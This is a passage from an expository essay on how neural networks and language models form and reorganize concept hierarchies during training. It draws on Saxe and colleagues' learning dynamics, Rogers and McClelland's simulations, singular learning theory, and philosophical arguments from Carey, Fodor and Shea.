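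Infants may develop in a similar order. Rogers and McClelland, in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, review experiments by Jean Mandler and others in which infants respond to very general distinctions between toy objects at about seven months and to finer ones only later. Psychologists disagree about what the infants are noticing. David Rakison found that 12-month-olds treat a toy cow with wheels like any other wheeled object, which suggests that they attend to large parts rather than kinds. But Sabina Pauen found that 11-month-olds can distinguish toy animals from toy furniture even when the two have similar legs, textures and markings.

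### How one distinction grows

Saxe and colleagues simplified the network until they could solve it. Each item has its own input neuron. A table of weights W₁ turns the input x into activity in a hidden layer, and a second table W₂ turns that activity into an estimate of each property:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The network is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds, so a single table of weights could give the same answers. The two-layer network still learns differently, because the change in each of its tables depends on the weights already in the other.

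After each example, training adjusts both tables slightly to reduce the squared error. If the adjustments are small, their average effect over all the examples is

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here C is the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each item is associated with each property, and C − W₂W₁ is what the network still has to learn. The superscript T means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped, and τ is a time constant that gets larger as the weight adjustments get smaller.

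The next step is to split C into simple parts by a standard method called singular value decomposition:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part is one distinction, such as the one between animals and plants. Its vector v gives every item a position, in this case positive for animals and negative for plants. Its vector u does the same for properties, with moving positive and having roots negative. The singular value s measures how much of the data the distinction accounts for.

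If the weights start out small and random, the distinctions grow almost independently of one another. Let b be the strength of one distinction in the first table and c its strength in the second. Then

τ db/dt = c(s − bc)

τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)

The two strengths stay roughly equal, so their product a, the strength of the distinction in the whole network, follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, fast in the middle, and slow again as a approaches s. With a starting strength of ε, the solution is the S-shaped curve

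a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/ε)

The time it takes to climb from ε to within ε of the final value is approximately

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

A distinction with twice the singular value thus takes about half as long to learn, apart from the small effect of the logarithm.

In a network with a single layer of weights, the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and the learning time is τ ln(s/ε), which no longer has s in the denominator. If the weights start at zero, all distinctions are 50 percent learned at the same time, and later 90 percent learned at the same time, so learning doesn't happen in stages.

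Saxe and colleagues generated artificial data from a family tree to explain why broad distinctions have large singular values. Each property starts at the root as present or absent and has a small chance of switching along every branch, so items that separated recently share more properties. They proved that the singular values of such data shrink from the top of the tree to the bottom. The time needed to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of branches at that level. If every branch splits into four, each level takes roughly twice as long to learn as the one above it.

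### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

Four items are enough to see the whole process. All four grow, the canary and salmon move, and the oak and rose have roots. Each also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

Let C be the plain table of these seven properties, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Each item has three properties. The two animals share two properties, the two plants share two, and an animal and a plant share one. These overlaps give the singular values s. For the pattern common to all four items, s² = 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animals against plants, s² = 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For canary against salmon, and for oak against rose, s² = 3 − 2 = 1. The learning times below use ε = 0.01.

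| Distinction | Positions of canary, salmon, oak, rose | s | Time with two layers | Time with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | ½, ½, ½, ½ | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animals and plants | ½, ½, −½, −½ | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary and salmon | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |
| Oak and rose | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

The two-layer network first learns what all four items share, then separates animals from plants, and finally separates the items within each pair. A one-layer network learns all of these at nearly the same time, with the broader distinctions taking slightly longer because a larger s means a larger initial gap to reduce to 0.01.

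Along the way, the two-layer network makes a mistake that nothing in its training data supports. Its estimate that a salmon can fly is the sum of what each distinction contributes. Only the canary flies, so a fully learned distinction contributes the canary's position multiplied by the salmon's. Writing a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the strengths in the first three rows of the table, the estimate is

¼(a₁/s₁) + ¼(a₂/s₂) − ½(a₃/s₃)

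At the start of training, the network's estimate that the salmon can fly is close to 0. It rises to 0.25 when the network learns what all the items share, since one item in four flies. It rises to 0.5 when the network learns to separate animals from plants, since one animal in two flies. It falls back to 0 when the network learns to separate the canary from the salmon.

These clean steps appear only when the starting weights are extremely small, so that each distinction is complete before the next begins. With ε = 0.01, the growth curves overlap and the estimate peaks at about 0.30, around time 1.8τ. With ε = 0.0001, it peaks at about 0.43. A one-layer network that starts from zero never makes the mistake, because its three contributions grow in proportion and always cancel.

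### Stages and false beliefs without regrouping

During training, the positions in the table stay fixed and only the strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃ change. This is the main argument for the refinement view. The network learns in sudden stages and temporarily makes a false prediction about salmon, but the arrangement of branches in its tree stays the same.

The distances in the hidden layer confirm this. The squared distance between canary and salmon is 2a₃, and the squared distance between canary and oak is a₂ + a₃. The distinction between animals and plants starts at the same strength as the finer ones but grows faster, so from then on a₂ is larger than a₃ and the canary is closer to the salmon than to the oak. Every triplet starts unresolved and resolves into its final form without reversing. The same reasoning applies to any evenly branching tree in which broader distinctions have larger singular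 values.

In the model of Saxe and colleagues, an abrupt change during training is a distinction growing from almost nothing to nearly full strength, without any regrouping of concepts. When the starting weights are tiny, almost nothing seems to happen for most of the training time, and then a whole group of answers improves at once. A researcher who saw only those answers could easily suspect that the concepts had been regrouped. Saxe and colleagues themselves introduce the psychological evidence as long periods of little change followed by "abrupt conceptual reorganization". Such stages matter for other questions, including how much one training example influences what the network learns from another.

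The temporary false belief has a similar explanation. Carey reported that some children say worms have bones, which they can't have learned from looking at worms. The salmon error shows how such a belief could arise even while the total squared error over all items and properties falls throughout training, because the quickest way to reduce the total sometimes increases the error on a particular fact. A checkpoint with more wrong answers about salmon than the previous one may still be converging on the same final tree.

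The model also explains why children generalize new facts more narrowly as they grow older. Suppose the network learns that canaries have a new property, and only the weights from the hidden layer to that property change. Its estimate for any other item then depends on how similar the item's hidden activity is to the canary's. If the network has learned only what all four items share, the estimate is 1 for the salmon, the oak and the rose. After it has separated animals from plants, the estimate is still 1 for the salmon but only 0.21 for the oak. By the end of training, the estimates are 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak.

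Of the signs of conceptual change seen in children and scientists, this network shows only differentiation. It does not regroup items as Carey's preschoolers do, who first group plants with rocks and later with animals. An advocate of refinement could reply that Carey misjudged the children's earlier concepts, as Gelman and Keil suspect, or that the information children receive changes as they grow up. The second reply abandons the proof's assumption that this information stays the same.

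### Where the proof stops applying

The solution assumes a linear network, uncorrelated inputs, small initial weights, and fixed training data that form a hierarchy. Some of these conditions matter much more than others for whether branches can move.

Linearity is the most obvious simplification, but nonlinear networks can learn distinctions in the same order. The network that Rogers and McClelland trained on eight items was nonlinear and still separated animals from plants first. However, nonlinear networks aren't guaranteed to learn in this order, and their distinctions don't have to keep the same positions throughout training. They can also learn combinations that no weighted sum can express, such as a property that matters in one context but not in another. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their linear network can't capture context-dependent reasoning and many other parts of human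 thought.

Even in a linear network, the hierarchy can reorganize during training if the inputs are correlated. In the example, the canary and the salmon each had their own input neuron. Pictures and sentences overlap, so learning about one affects the response to another from the start. If the matrix K holds the correlations between inputs, the part still to be learned becomes C − W₂W₁K. While the weights are small, the second term is negligible, and C determines which distinctions begin to grow. At the end of training the expression is zero, so the network's overall map W₂W₁ equals CK⁻¹. The distinctions in CK⁻¹ generally differ from those in C, so the positions of the items have to shift during training. Whether a branch moves depends on the particular correlations.

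If the training data change, C changes too, and so do the distinctions the network learns. This happened when Sobotka and colleagues retrained their models on a second arrangement of the invented entities. The assumption of fixed data fits ordinary pretraining better, because the text mixture usually stays the same throughout, but it fits poorly when a developer trains a finished model further on different material.

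The size of the starting weights affects both the stages and the final tree. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from large random weights and found that the two networks in a pair gave the same answers but had different similarities between items. A tree extracted from one of them would partly reflect its random start. Unequal starting strengths can also make items regroup during training. If the distinction between yellow and red starts out strong but has a small s, while the distinction between animals and plants starts out weak but has a large s, the first shrinks and the second grows under τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). The canary is then grouped with the sunflower early in training and with the robin later.

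If the data don't form a hierarchy, a triplet can reverse even when all the other assumptions hold. Saxe and colleagues note that some real properties cut across the tree, as male and female do among animals. Suppose eight items combine two kinds, two colors and two sizes, and the singular values are 1.5 for kind and 1 each for color and size. When the network has learned only the distinction of kind, a small yellow animal is closer to a large red animal than to a small yellow plant. At the end of training, its squared distance to the plant is proportional to 1.5, because only kind separates the two. Its squared distance to the large red animal is proportional to 2, because color and size both separate them. The small yellow animal is now closer to the plant, even though training only strengthened each distinction and didn't change which items it separates.

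Even with hierarchical data, the broadest distinction isn't always the strongest. People name a robin "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin", and psychologists call this middle level the basic level. Saxe and colleagues show that if birds and fish are sufficiently unlike each other, the distinction between them can have a larger singular value than the one between animals and plants, so the network would learn it first. The theory therefore predicts that a network learns the strongest distinctions first, and that it learns broad distinctions before fine ones only when the broad ones are stronger.

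### Classes of words in language models

The theory also applies to a simplified form of next-word prediction, the task language models are trained on. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) replace the table of properties with a table of which words can follow which contexts. They shift each column so that its average is zero, then split the table by singular value decomposition, as Saxe and colleagues split C. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on sentences of the form "The organism that hunts in groups is …". By epoch 20, the transformer distinguished contexts that call for an animal from those that call for a plant. It learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

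The exact mathematical result applies to a narrower setting than the experiment. It requires squared error, whereas language models normally train with cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct next word a low probability. It also lets the vector for each context take any value, although a real transformer has to compute that vector from the words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also found that, in more ordinary text, single distinctions often made no sense to a human reader. Recognizable groups such as past-tense verbs or numbers appeared only in combinations of five to seven distinctions. The concepts people recognize in a model may therefore not be the units whose growth the theory describes.

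Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, provide evidence from a language model trained on ordinary web text. They followed GPT-2 small through about 450 checkpoints to find out whether it learns classes of verbs before it learns how individual verbs are used. One class contained verbs of transfer, such as "give" and "sell", and another contained verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". Both can come before "to the", but transfer verbs are usually followed by a recipient and motion verbs by a place. Jian and Manning collected real sentences, cut them off after "to the", and averaged the model's next-word probabilities for each verb. They then measured how much these averages differed between verbs.

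The difference between the two classes appeared about 50 training steps before any difference between verbs of the same class. For a second pair of classes, represented by verbs such as "meet" and "spray", the two kinds of difference appeared together. The gap between classes peaked by step 1,000 or 3,000, depending on the pair, while verbs within a class kept moving apart until training ended at step 400,000. In a simple count of which words occur near each verb, individual verbs diverged before the classes did, so the model's order isn't just a property of the text.

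This is good evidence for refinement on a small scale. A few verbs never became clearly closer to their own class, but the share that was clearly closer to the other class fell toward zero. But the study covers only one small model, three random starts and two levels of grammatical classification. It doesn't show that GPT-2 learns about animals before it learns about birds, or that a larger set of verb classes would keep the same arrangement throughout training.

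### Simple statistics and easy skills

Other researchers have found that networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which can look like further support for refinement. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied networks that classify small photographs. Early in training, the networks relied on the average value of each pixel in a class and on how pairs of pixels vary together. They used patterns involving more pixels only later. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) analyzes the simplest case, a single artificial neuron. The neuron's dividing line between two classes depends first on their averages, then also on their pairwise statistics, and finally on higher-order ones.

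The stages can be as distinct as those in the linear network. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) describes a two-layer network trained to separate two artificial classes that differed in their averages, pairwise statistics and higher-order statistics. Test sets containing only some of these differences showed that the network learned them in order of complexity, with long periods of no improvement in between. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains this order mathematically by writing the network's error as a sum of terms. The term for patterns of n inputs carries the factor 1/n!, so complicated patterns contribute very little at the start.

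But a simple statistic does not have to correspond to a broad concept. Average color can separate a red bird from a blue one, which is a fine distinction, while separating birds from airplanes may require knowledge of shape. A network that learns simple statistics first might therefore sort pictures by color and later regroup them by shape. The preference for simple statistics is compatible with both views, and in a case like this it would cause the reorganization.

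The broadest recent study of the order in which language models learn is about skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", meaning that models acquire skills in a stable order without anyone arranging the training text that way. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", and naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints of ten models from four families, including Pythia and OLMo 2, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly.

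The skills appeared in a similar order in all the models. Copying came early, followed by switching between capital and small letters, changing word forms, and translating, with multistep arithmetic and harder combinations toward the end. Liu and colleagues compared the order for every pair of models with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average over 45 pairs was 0.81, and the lowest value was 0.64. The models had trained on different text datasets, so the order doesn't depend on one dataset.

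The agreement depends heavily on how one defines learning. When a skill counted as learned once a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. Liu and colleagues suspect that this definition is misleading, because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. Their fixed threshold of 80 percent avoids this problem, but it also makes difficulty more important, because almost any model will reach 80 percent late on a hard task.

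In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three it appeared before both. Those three all involved finding the first letter of a text, so the separate test for that skill may have been harder than using it within a longer task.

Liu and colleagues also connected the order of learning to the models' internal activity. For each task, they extracted a vector that represents what a model does when it answers correctly. They then used the accuracy curves of tasks with similar vectors to predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. Predictions based only on simple tasks had larger errors for every model, which suggests that combined tasks share something beyond their parts.

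These results are evidence that models learn easy skills before hard ones, and often the parts of a skill before the whole, but only weak evidence that they learn broad concepts before fine ones. Writing "RUNNING" adds a second operation to writing "running"; it is not a kind of writing "running" in the way that a canary is a kind of bird. None of the tasks requires a model to sort the same things at two levels of a hierarchy, and a model could learn all 91 in the expected order whether its groups of animals stayed fixed or changed completely. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to follow the concepts themselves across checkpoints, for example by tracking features.

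## The view that training can rebuild the hierarchy

The small network that separated animals from plants, and then birds from fish, does not always learn in that order. Rogers and McClelland also trained it in ways that made it group its items by color first and by kind later. In one of the three versions of this simulation, the items regroup even though the training data never change.

### From colors to kinds

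The items were four birds, four fish, four trees and four flowers. As before, the network learned to answer questions about what each item looks like, what it can do, what parts it has, and what it is called at three levels of generality. An item's appearance had little to do with its kind. The rose, the robin, the salmon and the maple were all red, and the daisy, the canary, the sunflower and the sunfish were all yellow. Items of the same kind mostly shared the other answers.

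In the simplest version, the network learned only about appearance for the first 500 epochs. Its tree then mostly followed color, with the four red items on one branch and the four yellow ones on another. Rogers and McClelland next added all the other questions. With further training, the items regrouped into birds, fish, trees and flowers, and these groups joined into animals and plants.

Most of the tree changes in the process. To simplify, suppose the eight red and yellow items begin in two undivided color groups and end in a tree divided cleanly by kind. Color resolves 48 of their 56 triplets at first, and 38 of those 48 later reverse.

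The regrouping also happens when the training data changes gradually. In one version of the experiment, training included every type of question from the start, but at first each question about abilities, parts or names came up once for every 100 times a question about appearance did. That rose by one every ten epochs, to twice per 100, then three times, until all the questions were equally common after about 1,000 epochs. At epoch 120 the tree still grouped items by color. By epoch 650 it grouped them by kind, although questions about appearance were still about one and a half times as common as the others.

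Rogers and McClelland wanted to show that groups formed from early experience can break up when later experience has a different structure. They do not believe that children sort living things by color.

### The same data, a different tree

In both of these versions, the training data changed along the way. Rogers and McClelland (2007), in *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, describe another in which the data stayed the same. Here the network had to give an item's appearance along with the answer to every question. When asked what parts a robin has, it had to switch on "red" as well as "wings". They compare this to a child, who sees what a dog looks like at every encounter but learns what is inside it only rarely, for example in a science class.

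After 500 epochs the network had formed small clusters that mixed different kinds of things. One held the red items (the rose, robin and salmon) and the sunflower, which is not red but is pretty like the rose and big like the salmon. Another held the sunfish, daisy and canary, which are all yellow. By epoch 2,500 the network had grouped the items into birds, fish, flowers and trees, as it had in the versions with changing data.

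Appearance shapes the first groups because it comes up every time. The later groups come from coherent covariation, which also explains why the earlier network learned about the canary's wings before its color. The canary's parts, abilities and names come up less often than its appearance, but the corrections for them add up in the same weights, those from the canary's input to the inner layer. Once the network gives the right colors, color stops producing corrections.

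According to Rogers and McClelland's convergence principle, a network picks up the structure that different kinds of question have in common only if errors from all of them reach some shared set of weights. Most language models meet this condition at least in part, because mostly the same weights process text on every subject.

The red cluster splits up (differentiation), and flowers from several clusters come together (coalescence). The later groups are neither parts of the earlier ones nor combinations of them, and Rogers and McClelland suggest that one might call the later system incommensurate with the earlier one. The groups fit Kuhn's definition, since the red things overlap with the flowers and neither group contains the other. However, the later network still has to activate "red" for the rose and the robin. Color has become an ordinary property instead of a basis for grouping, which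 is a smaller loss than the failure of translation that Kuhn described.

Some colleagues of Rogers and McClelland doubted that adults ever merge animals and plants into one concept. Perhaps adults only notice that the two have some things in common. A network can develop either pattern, depending on its experience. Even in the fully trained network, when the question is about appearance, the layer that combines item and question still represents the canary as close to the flowers as to the other birds. A researcher who looked only at that layer and asked only that question could miss the regrouping.

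### Frequent facts and coherent facts

In the linear model of Saxe and colleagues, a single number s determines both how fast a distinction grows and how strong it finally becomes. A distinction that is stronger than another early in training is therefore also stronger at the end. This no longer holds when some facts come up more often than others.

Suppose that the properties belonging to one distinction come up in only a fraction p of the training examples, and that the network receives no correction for them in the rest. The growth equation becomes

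τ da/dt = 2pa(s − a)

The distinction now grows at a rate that depends on p times s, but it still levels off at s. Frequency affects only the speed, while the number of properties that go together affects both the speed and the final strength.

In another example with the canary, sunflower, robin and rose, color has s = 1 and appears every time. Kind has s = 2, because several properties go with it, and appears one time in five. Both distinctions start at a strength of 0.01.

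| Time | Strength of color | Strength of kind | Nearest to the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2τ | 0.36 | 0.05 | sunflower |
| 4τ | 0.97 | 0.22 | sunflower |
| 8τ | 1.00 | 1.50 | robin |
| 12τ | 1.00 | 1.97 | robin |

The two strengths become equal at about 6.6τ, which is when all four triplets reverse. The network is linear, the data are constant and both strengths grow smoothly. If questions about color and kind were equally common, kind would lead from the start and no triplet would reverse.

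The same equation covers the versions with changing data. Setting p to zero for kind early in training gives a network that starts with appearance alone, and raising p slowly gives the gradual version. Rogers and McClelland's own network does not follow this equation exactly, because it was nonlinear and received the question as an input. But the equation shows that the refinement argument is wrong to assume that the distinctions that grow fastest also end up strongest. If they don't, the tree can reorganize even while the distinctions in the data stay fixed, as Saxe and colleagues proved they do in their model.

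### What this implies for language models

Developers usually keep the mixture of text roughly constant during most of pretraining, so the version with constant data is the closest match. Some facts are also much easier to learn from text than others. Every sentence that mentions whales shows how the word is used grammatically, but few mention milk or lungs. If language models behave like the small network, they should first group words by form and grammatical use, and later by properties that are consistent across many different texts. The reversed triplets should mostly involve items that these two groupings place differently.

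The data change much more between phases of training, for example when a developer trains a finished model further on conversations or computer code. This resembles the version in which the network first learned only about appearance. But the small network's first phase included none of the other questions, whereas pretraining covers almost every subject. Later phases of language model training are also usually short compared with pretraining, while the small network's second phase was at least as long as its first. A change of data may therefore rearrange a language model's concepts less than it rearranged the 16 plants and animals. Sobotka and colleagues' results fit this expectation. They retrained models on a second arrangement of invented entities and found that the regrouping was gradual and incomplete.

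### Trading fit against complexity

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a different reason to expect stages in training. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a simple example in which the loss, a measure of error, equals (u + v)² for two weights u and v. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. Solutions with this kind of freedom are called degenerate.

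The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how little the weights can vary near a solution without raising the loss much. The nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the solution's own form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With one weight w and a loss of w², the region is 2√ε wide, so λ is ½. With a loss of w⁴, λ is ¼. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The loss (u + v)² involves two weights, but its λ is only ½, the same as for w². A low λ therefore indicates a simple solution, one that leaves the weights more freedom to vary.

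The theory describes a Bayesian learner. Instead of adjusting one set of weights, such a learner assigns a probability to every possible set and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. The probability of the region around a solution depends on its free energy F, and lower free energy means higher probability. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give the main terms after n examples as

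F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss. The first term penalizes poor fit and grows in proportion to n. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. A simple solution can therefore win while there are few examples and lose to a more accurate, more complex one later.

Suppose the simple solution has an average loss of 0.50 and a λ of 5, and the complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 15. After 1,000 examples their free energies are about 535 and 594, so the simple solution has almost all the probability. After 100,000 examples they are about 50,058 and 49,173, so the complex solution has almost all of it. The free energies are equal at about 9,100 examples. Around that point, the complex solution's probability rises from 1 percent to 99 percent within about 1,000 examples, although the evidence accumulates steadily.

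On this account, training can do more than develop fixed distinctions, because the old and new solutions can be far apart and work differently. But a transition need not regroup concepts. The coefficient λ is a single number, and two solutions with the same λ could group animals quite differently.

Ordinary training also differs from Bayesian learning because it updates one set of weights step by step. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that in very small networks, both processes jump between ways of encoding the data. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests the theory on other small networks, including some that generalize suddenly. Some results matched known scaling laws, and others deviated from the theory.

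### When "dog" stops helping "sparrow"

If a network learns in stages, a training example may have different effects at different times. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied the influence of one example on another, meaning how much the loss on the second changes when the first is given extra weight. They trained the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues on eight items, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow, a penguin and a pine.

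Weighting the dog more heavily in training helped with learning the sparrow while the network was separating animals from plants. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the extra weight made its answers for the sparrow worse, just as learning that a canary can fly had worsened the answers for the salmon in the earlier network. The harm was greatest when the mammal and bird branches separated.

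To check these results, Lee and colleagues retrained the network without the dog, compared the loss on every other item throughout training, and found a similar pattern. They also removed examples for only short periods, which changed the loss most when they did it at the stage where the measured influence peaked.

They had predicted such peaks from singular learning theory. Suppose a learner is moving from solution U to solution V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. Part of the link between examples i and j is then

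π_U π_V (change in loss on i)(change in loss on j)

where each change is the difference in expected loss between the two solutions. The product π_U π_V is largest when both probabilities are one half, in the middle of the transition. The peaks are highest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, so they can help researchers find out what a transition was about.

But the dog also turns from a help into a hindrance in a model whose tree never changes. The data fix the distinctions in that model, and mammals and birds separate within the animal branch. A transition between stages is therefore not in itself a reorganization, even if it reverses the effect of a training example. An example that first hurts and later helps would be a better hint of one. In the color example, extra weight on the robin would hurt performance on the canary while the network was learning color and improve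 it later, when the network was learning kinds. Even this would not be proof, since a property that cuts across the tree can have the same effect without reversing any triplets.

Influence also changes direction in Pythia. Very early in training, learning about opening brackets helps the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa. Each soon starts to hinder learning of the other as the model learns to tell them apart, which also happened with the dog and the sparrow. Lee and colleagues found other effects that rise and fall without changing direction. The influence among tokens that continue a repeated pattern starts to strengthen around step 128, peaks at about step 30,000 and then declines.

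### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages in transformers by estimating λ at many checkpoints and placing a boundary wherever the estimate briefly leveled off. In one of their two models, a language model with about 3 million parameters, they found five stages and then examined what the model could do in each.

By step 900 the model had learned which token tends to follow the current one. By step 6,500 it had also learned common sequences of three or four tokens and had begun to use the position of each token. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, a set of components that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Some of these components had started to pass information to one another between steps 900 and 6,500, before the model's output showed any sign of the circuit. The researchers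 found no significant change after step 17,000.

The other model, with about 50,000 parameters, received pairs of numbers that followed a hidden rule and had to predict the next answer. It first ignored the examples and gave the best answer it could without them. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to work out the rule. It then kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones. In this later period, λ fell and many weights in one part of the network shrank to zero.

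The fall in λ is a problem for the simplest form of the refinement view, in which training only adds detail. In the linear model and the standard examples from singular learning theory, solutions become steadily more complex. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a solution can also reduce its free energy by becoming simpler at the same loss, but they consider a full explanation an open problem. λ also fell in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and they do not know exactly what became simpler.

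These stages describe how the models make predictions, and nobody measured which things the models treated as similar. A model could form an induction circuit without changing its hierarchy of animals. The stages also mostly build on one another, from single tokens to short sequences to patterns across a whole text. They are evidence that a transformer can develop in distinct periods, but not that its concepts reorganize.

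More recent work extends this program to larger models, where the measurements are harder to interpret. To estimate λ, researchers sample weight settings around the trained ones and average the loss across the samples. Ji and colleagues found that in the Pythia model with a billion parameters, the usual method moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. If the samples stay close enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflects only the spread the researchers chose for the samples.

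They developed a more restricted measurement and tested it on matching closing brackets to opening ones, a skill whose mechanism they could identify separately. They found the responsible components by intervening on them and checking how the predictions changed, then measured the geometry of the loss around all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. Between consecutive checkpoints, changes in how steeply the loss rises around a component's weights correlated with changes in that component's effect on the predictions (median rank correlation 0.51). But much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so the steepness is better evidence of when a mechanism changes than of where it is.

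The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a model's loss can drop suddenly without an abrupt change in any single component. It is therefore safer to compare the concept trees from before and after a transition than to infer from the transition alone that concepts have regrouped.

### Is a new grouping a new theory?

Psychologists who compare children's concepts to scientific theories could accept all of these results and still object that a new pattern of similarities is not a new theory, because a theory contains causes and explanations. People think that wings matter to birds because wings make flight possible, whereas the small network has learned only that wings and flight go together. Partly for this reason, Rogers and McClelland expected that their simulations would not fully convince Carey and many others.

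Several experiments show that causes affect how people classify things. Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that ended up looking like a skunk. Young children said it had become a skunk whatever had happened to it. Older children said it was still a raccoon if it was wearing a costume, but many accepted that it had become a skunk if it had received an injection as a baby and grown up to look the same as it did in the costume.

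Woo-kyoung Ahn told two groups of students about an invented orchid. Both groups learned that 80 percent of the flowers contain a certain chemical and 80 percent attract male bees. One group heard that the chemical attracts the bees, and the other heard that the bees leave the chemical behind. When judging flowers with only one of the two properties, each group was more willing to count a flower as the new orchid if it had the property they had been told was the cause. The percentages cannot explain this difference, because they were the same for both groups.

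Rogers and McClelland reply that causal knowledge is knowledge of what tends to follow what, and that a network can learn it the same way it learns other knowledge. Children see many people put on costumes and take them off. A network with a memory of earlier events could learn from such sequences that a person in a costume keeps most of their properties. In a related simulation by Munakata and colleagues, a network learned to keep representing an object while a screen hid it, because the object reappeared whenever the screen moved away. On this view, causes have no special status, though the word "cause" and the explanations people hear can affect what a network learns.

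They also doubt that explanations reveal much about how people reach their judgments. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people often explain their own behavior in ways that have little to do with its causes. A child in Massey and Gelman's study might say that an unfamiliar animal can move up a hill because it has feet. The child may have learned to give such explanations without using them to reach the judgment.

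This reply is plausible but incomplete. Rogers and McClelland did not simulate the raccoon or the orchid, and the network of Munakata and colleagues dealt with a much simpler problem. Rogers and McClelland also decline to say that their networks contain theories, because a scientific theory has explicit principles from which people can derive results step by step. Their simulations therefore show that training can regroup concepts in the way Carey describes, but not that the regrouped concepts play the explanatory role she gives them. If a language model formed a new tree, researchers would still have to test whether the model also changed its predictions about what happens when one property causes another.

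### Can a network learn a truly new concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no learner can acquire a concept that its existing concepts cannot define. Clatterbuck and Gentry lay out his argument in *Learning incommensurate concepts*. To learn a concept is to confirm a hypothesis about what it means, and a learner can confirm only hypotheses that it can already represent. If the learner's existing concepts cannot define the new one, the learner cannot represent the hypothesis, and so cannot learn the concept. Fodor thought that most everyday concepts, such as doorknob, have no definition in simpler terms, and concluded that they must be innate.

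Carey's answer was that learners can pick up a set of symbols first and fill in their meanings later. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea uses neural networks to give a more general answer. Fodor had dismissed networks with a dilemma about the units over which a network spreads each representation. If the units are like neurons, he argued, describing them explains only how the brain stores its concepts. If they are representations themselves, the network just builds concepts out of simpler ones.

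Shea argues for a third possibility, that training can turn correlations into representations without requiring a stated hypothesis at any step. A unit's activity can correlate with something in the world without representing it, just as smoke correlates with fire. In one network that classified colors, the input was 96 ones and zeros, the binary digits of 12 measurements of light. A single digit did not stand for anything on its own.

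Shea's main example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to convert English spelling into speech sounds. Before training, its hidden layer had no relevant groups. After training, the layer's activity fell into one region for vowels and another for consonants, and the rest of the network used this division to choose the right sound. The letters in the input helped cause the new groups, but the network did not define a vowel as some combination of letters. Shea applies two philosophical theories of what gives a representation its content, one of them Fodor's own, and on both, the hidden layer represents vowels only after training.

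NETtalk is a better example here than the network that regrouped its plants and animals. That network was trained to output names such as "bird" and "plant", so a critic could say that the trainers supplied the new concepts. NETtalk was trained to produce individual sounds, and nobody gave it the category of vowels.

Shea agrees with Fodor that no chain of reasoning leads from the old representations to the new one, so what the old ones mean cannot explain how the new one arose. But he thinks Fodor was wrong to infer that the new one must be innate. Fodor later made the weaker claim that innate structure might determine which concepts a brain can settle into. Someone could make a similar claim about networks, since a network's design limits the functions it can compute. But then "innate" would cover everything a system could ever learn, including the concept of a carburetor.

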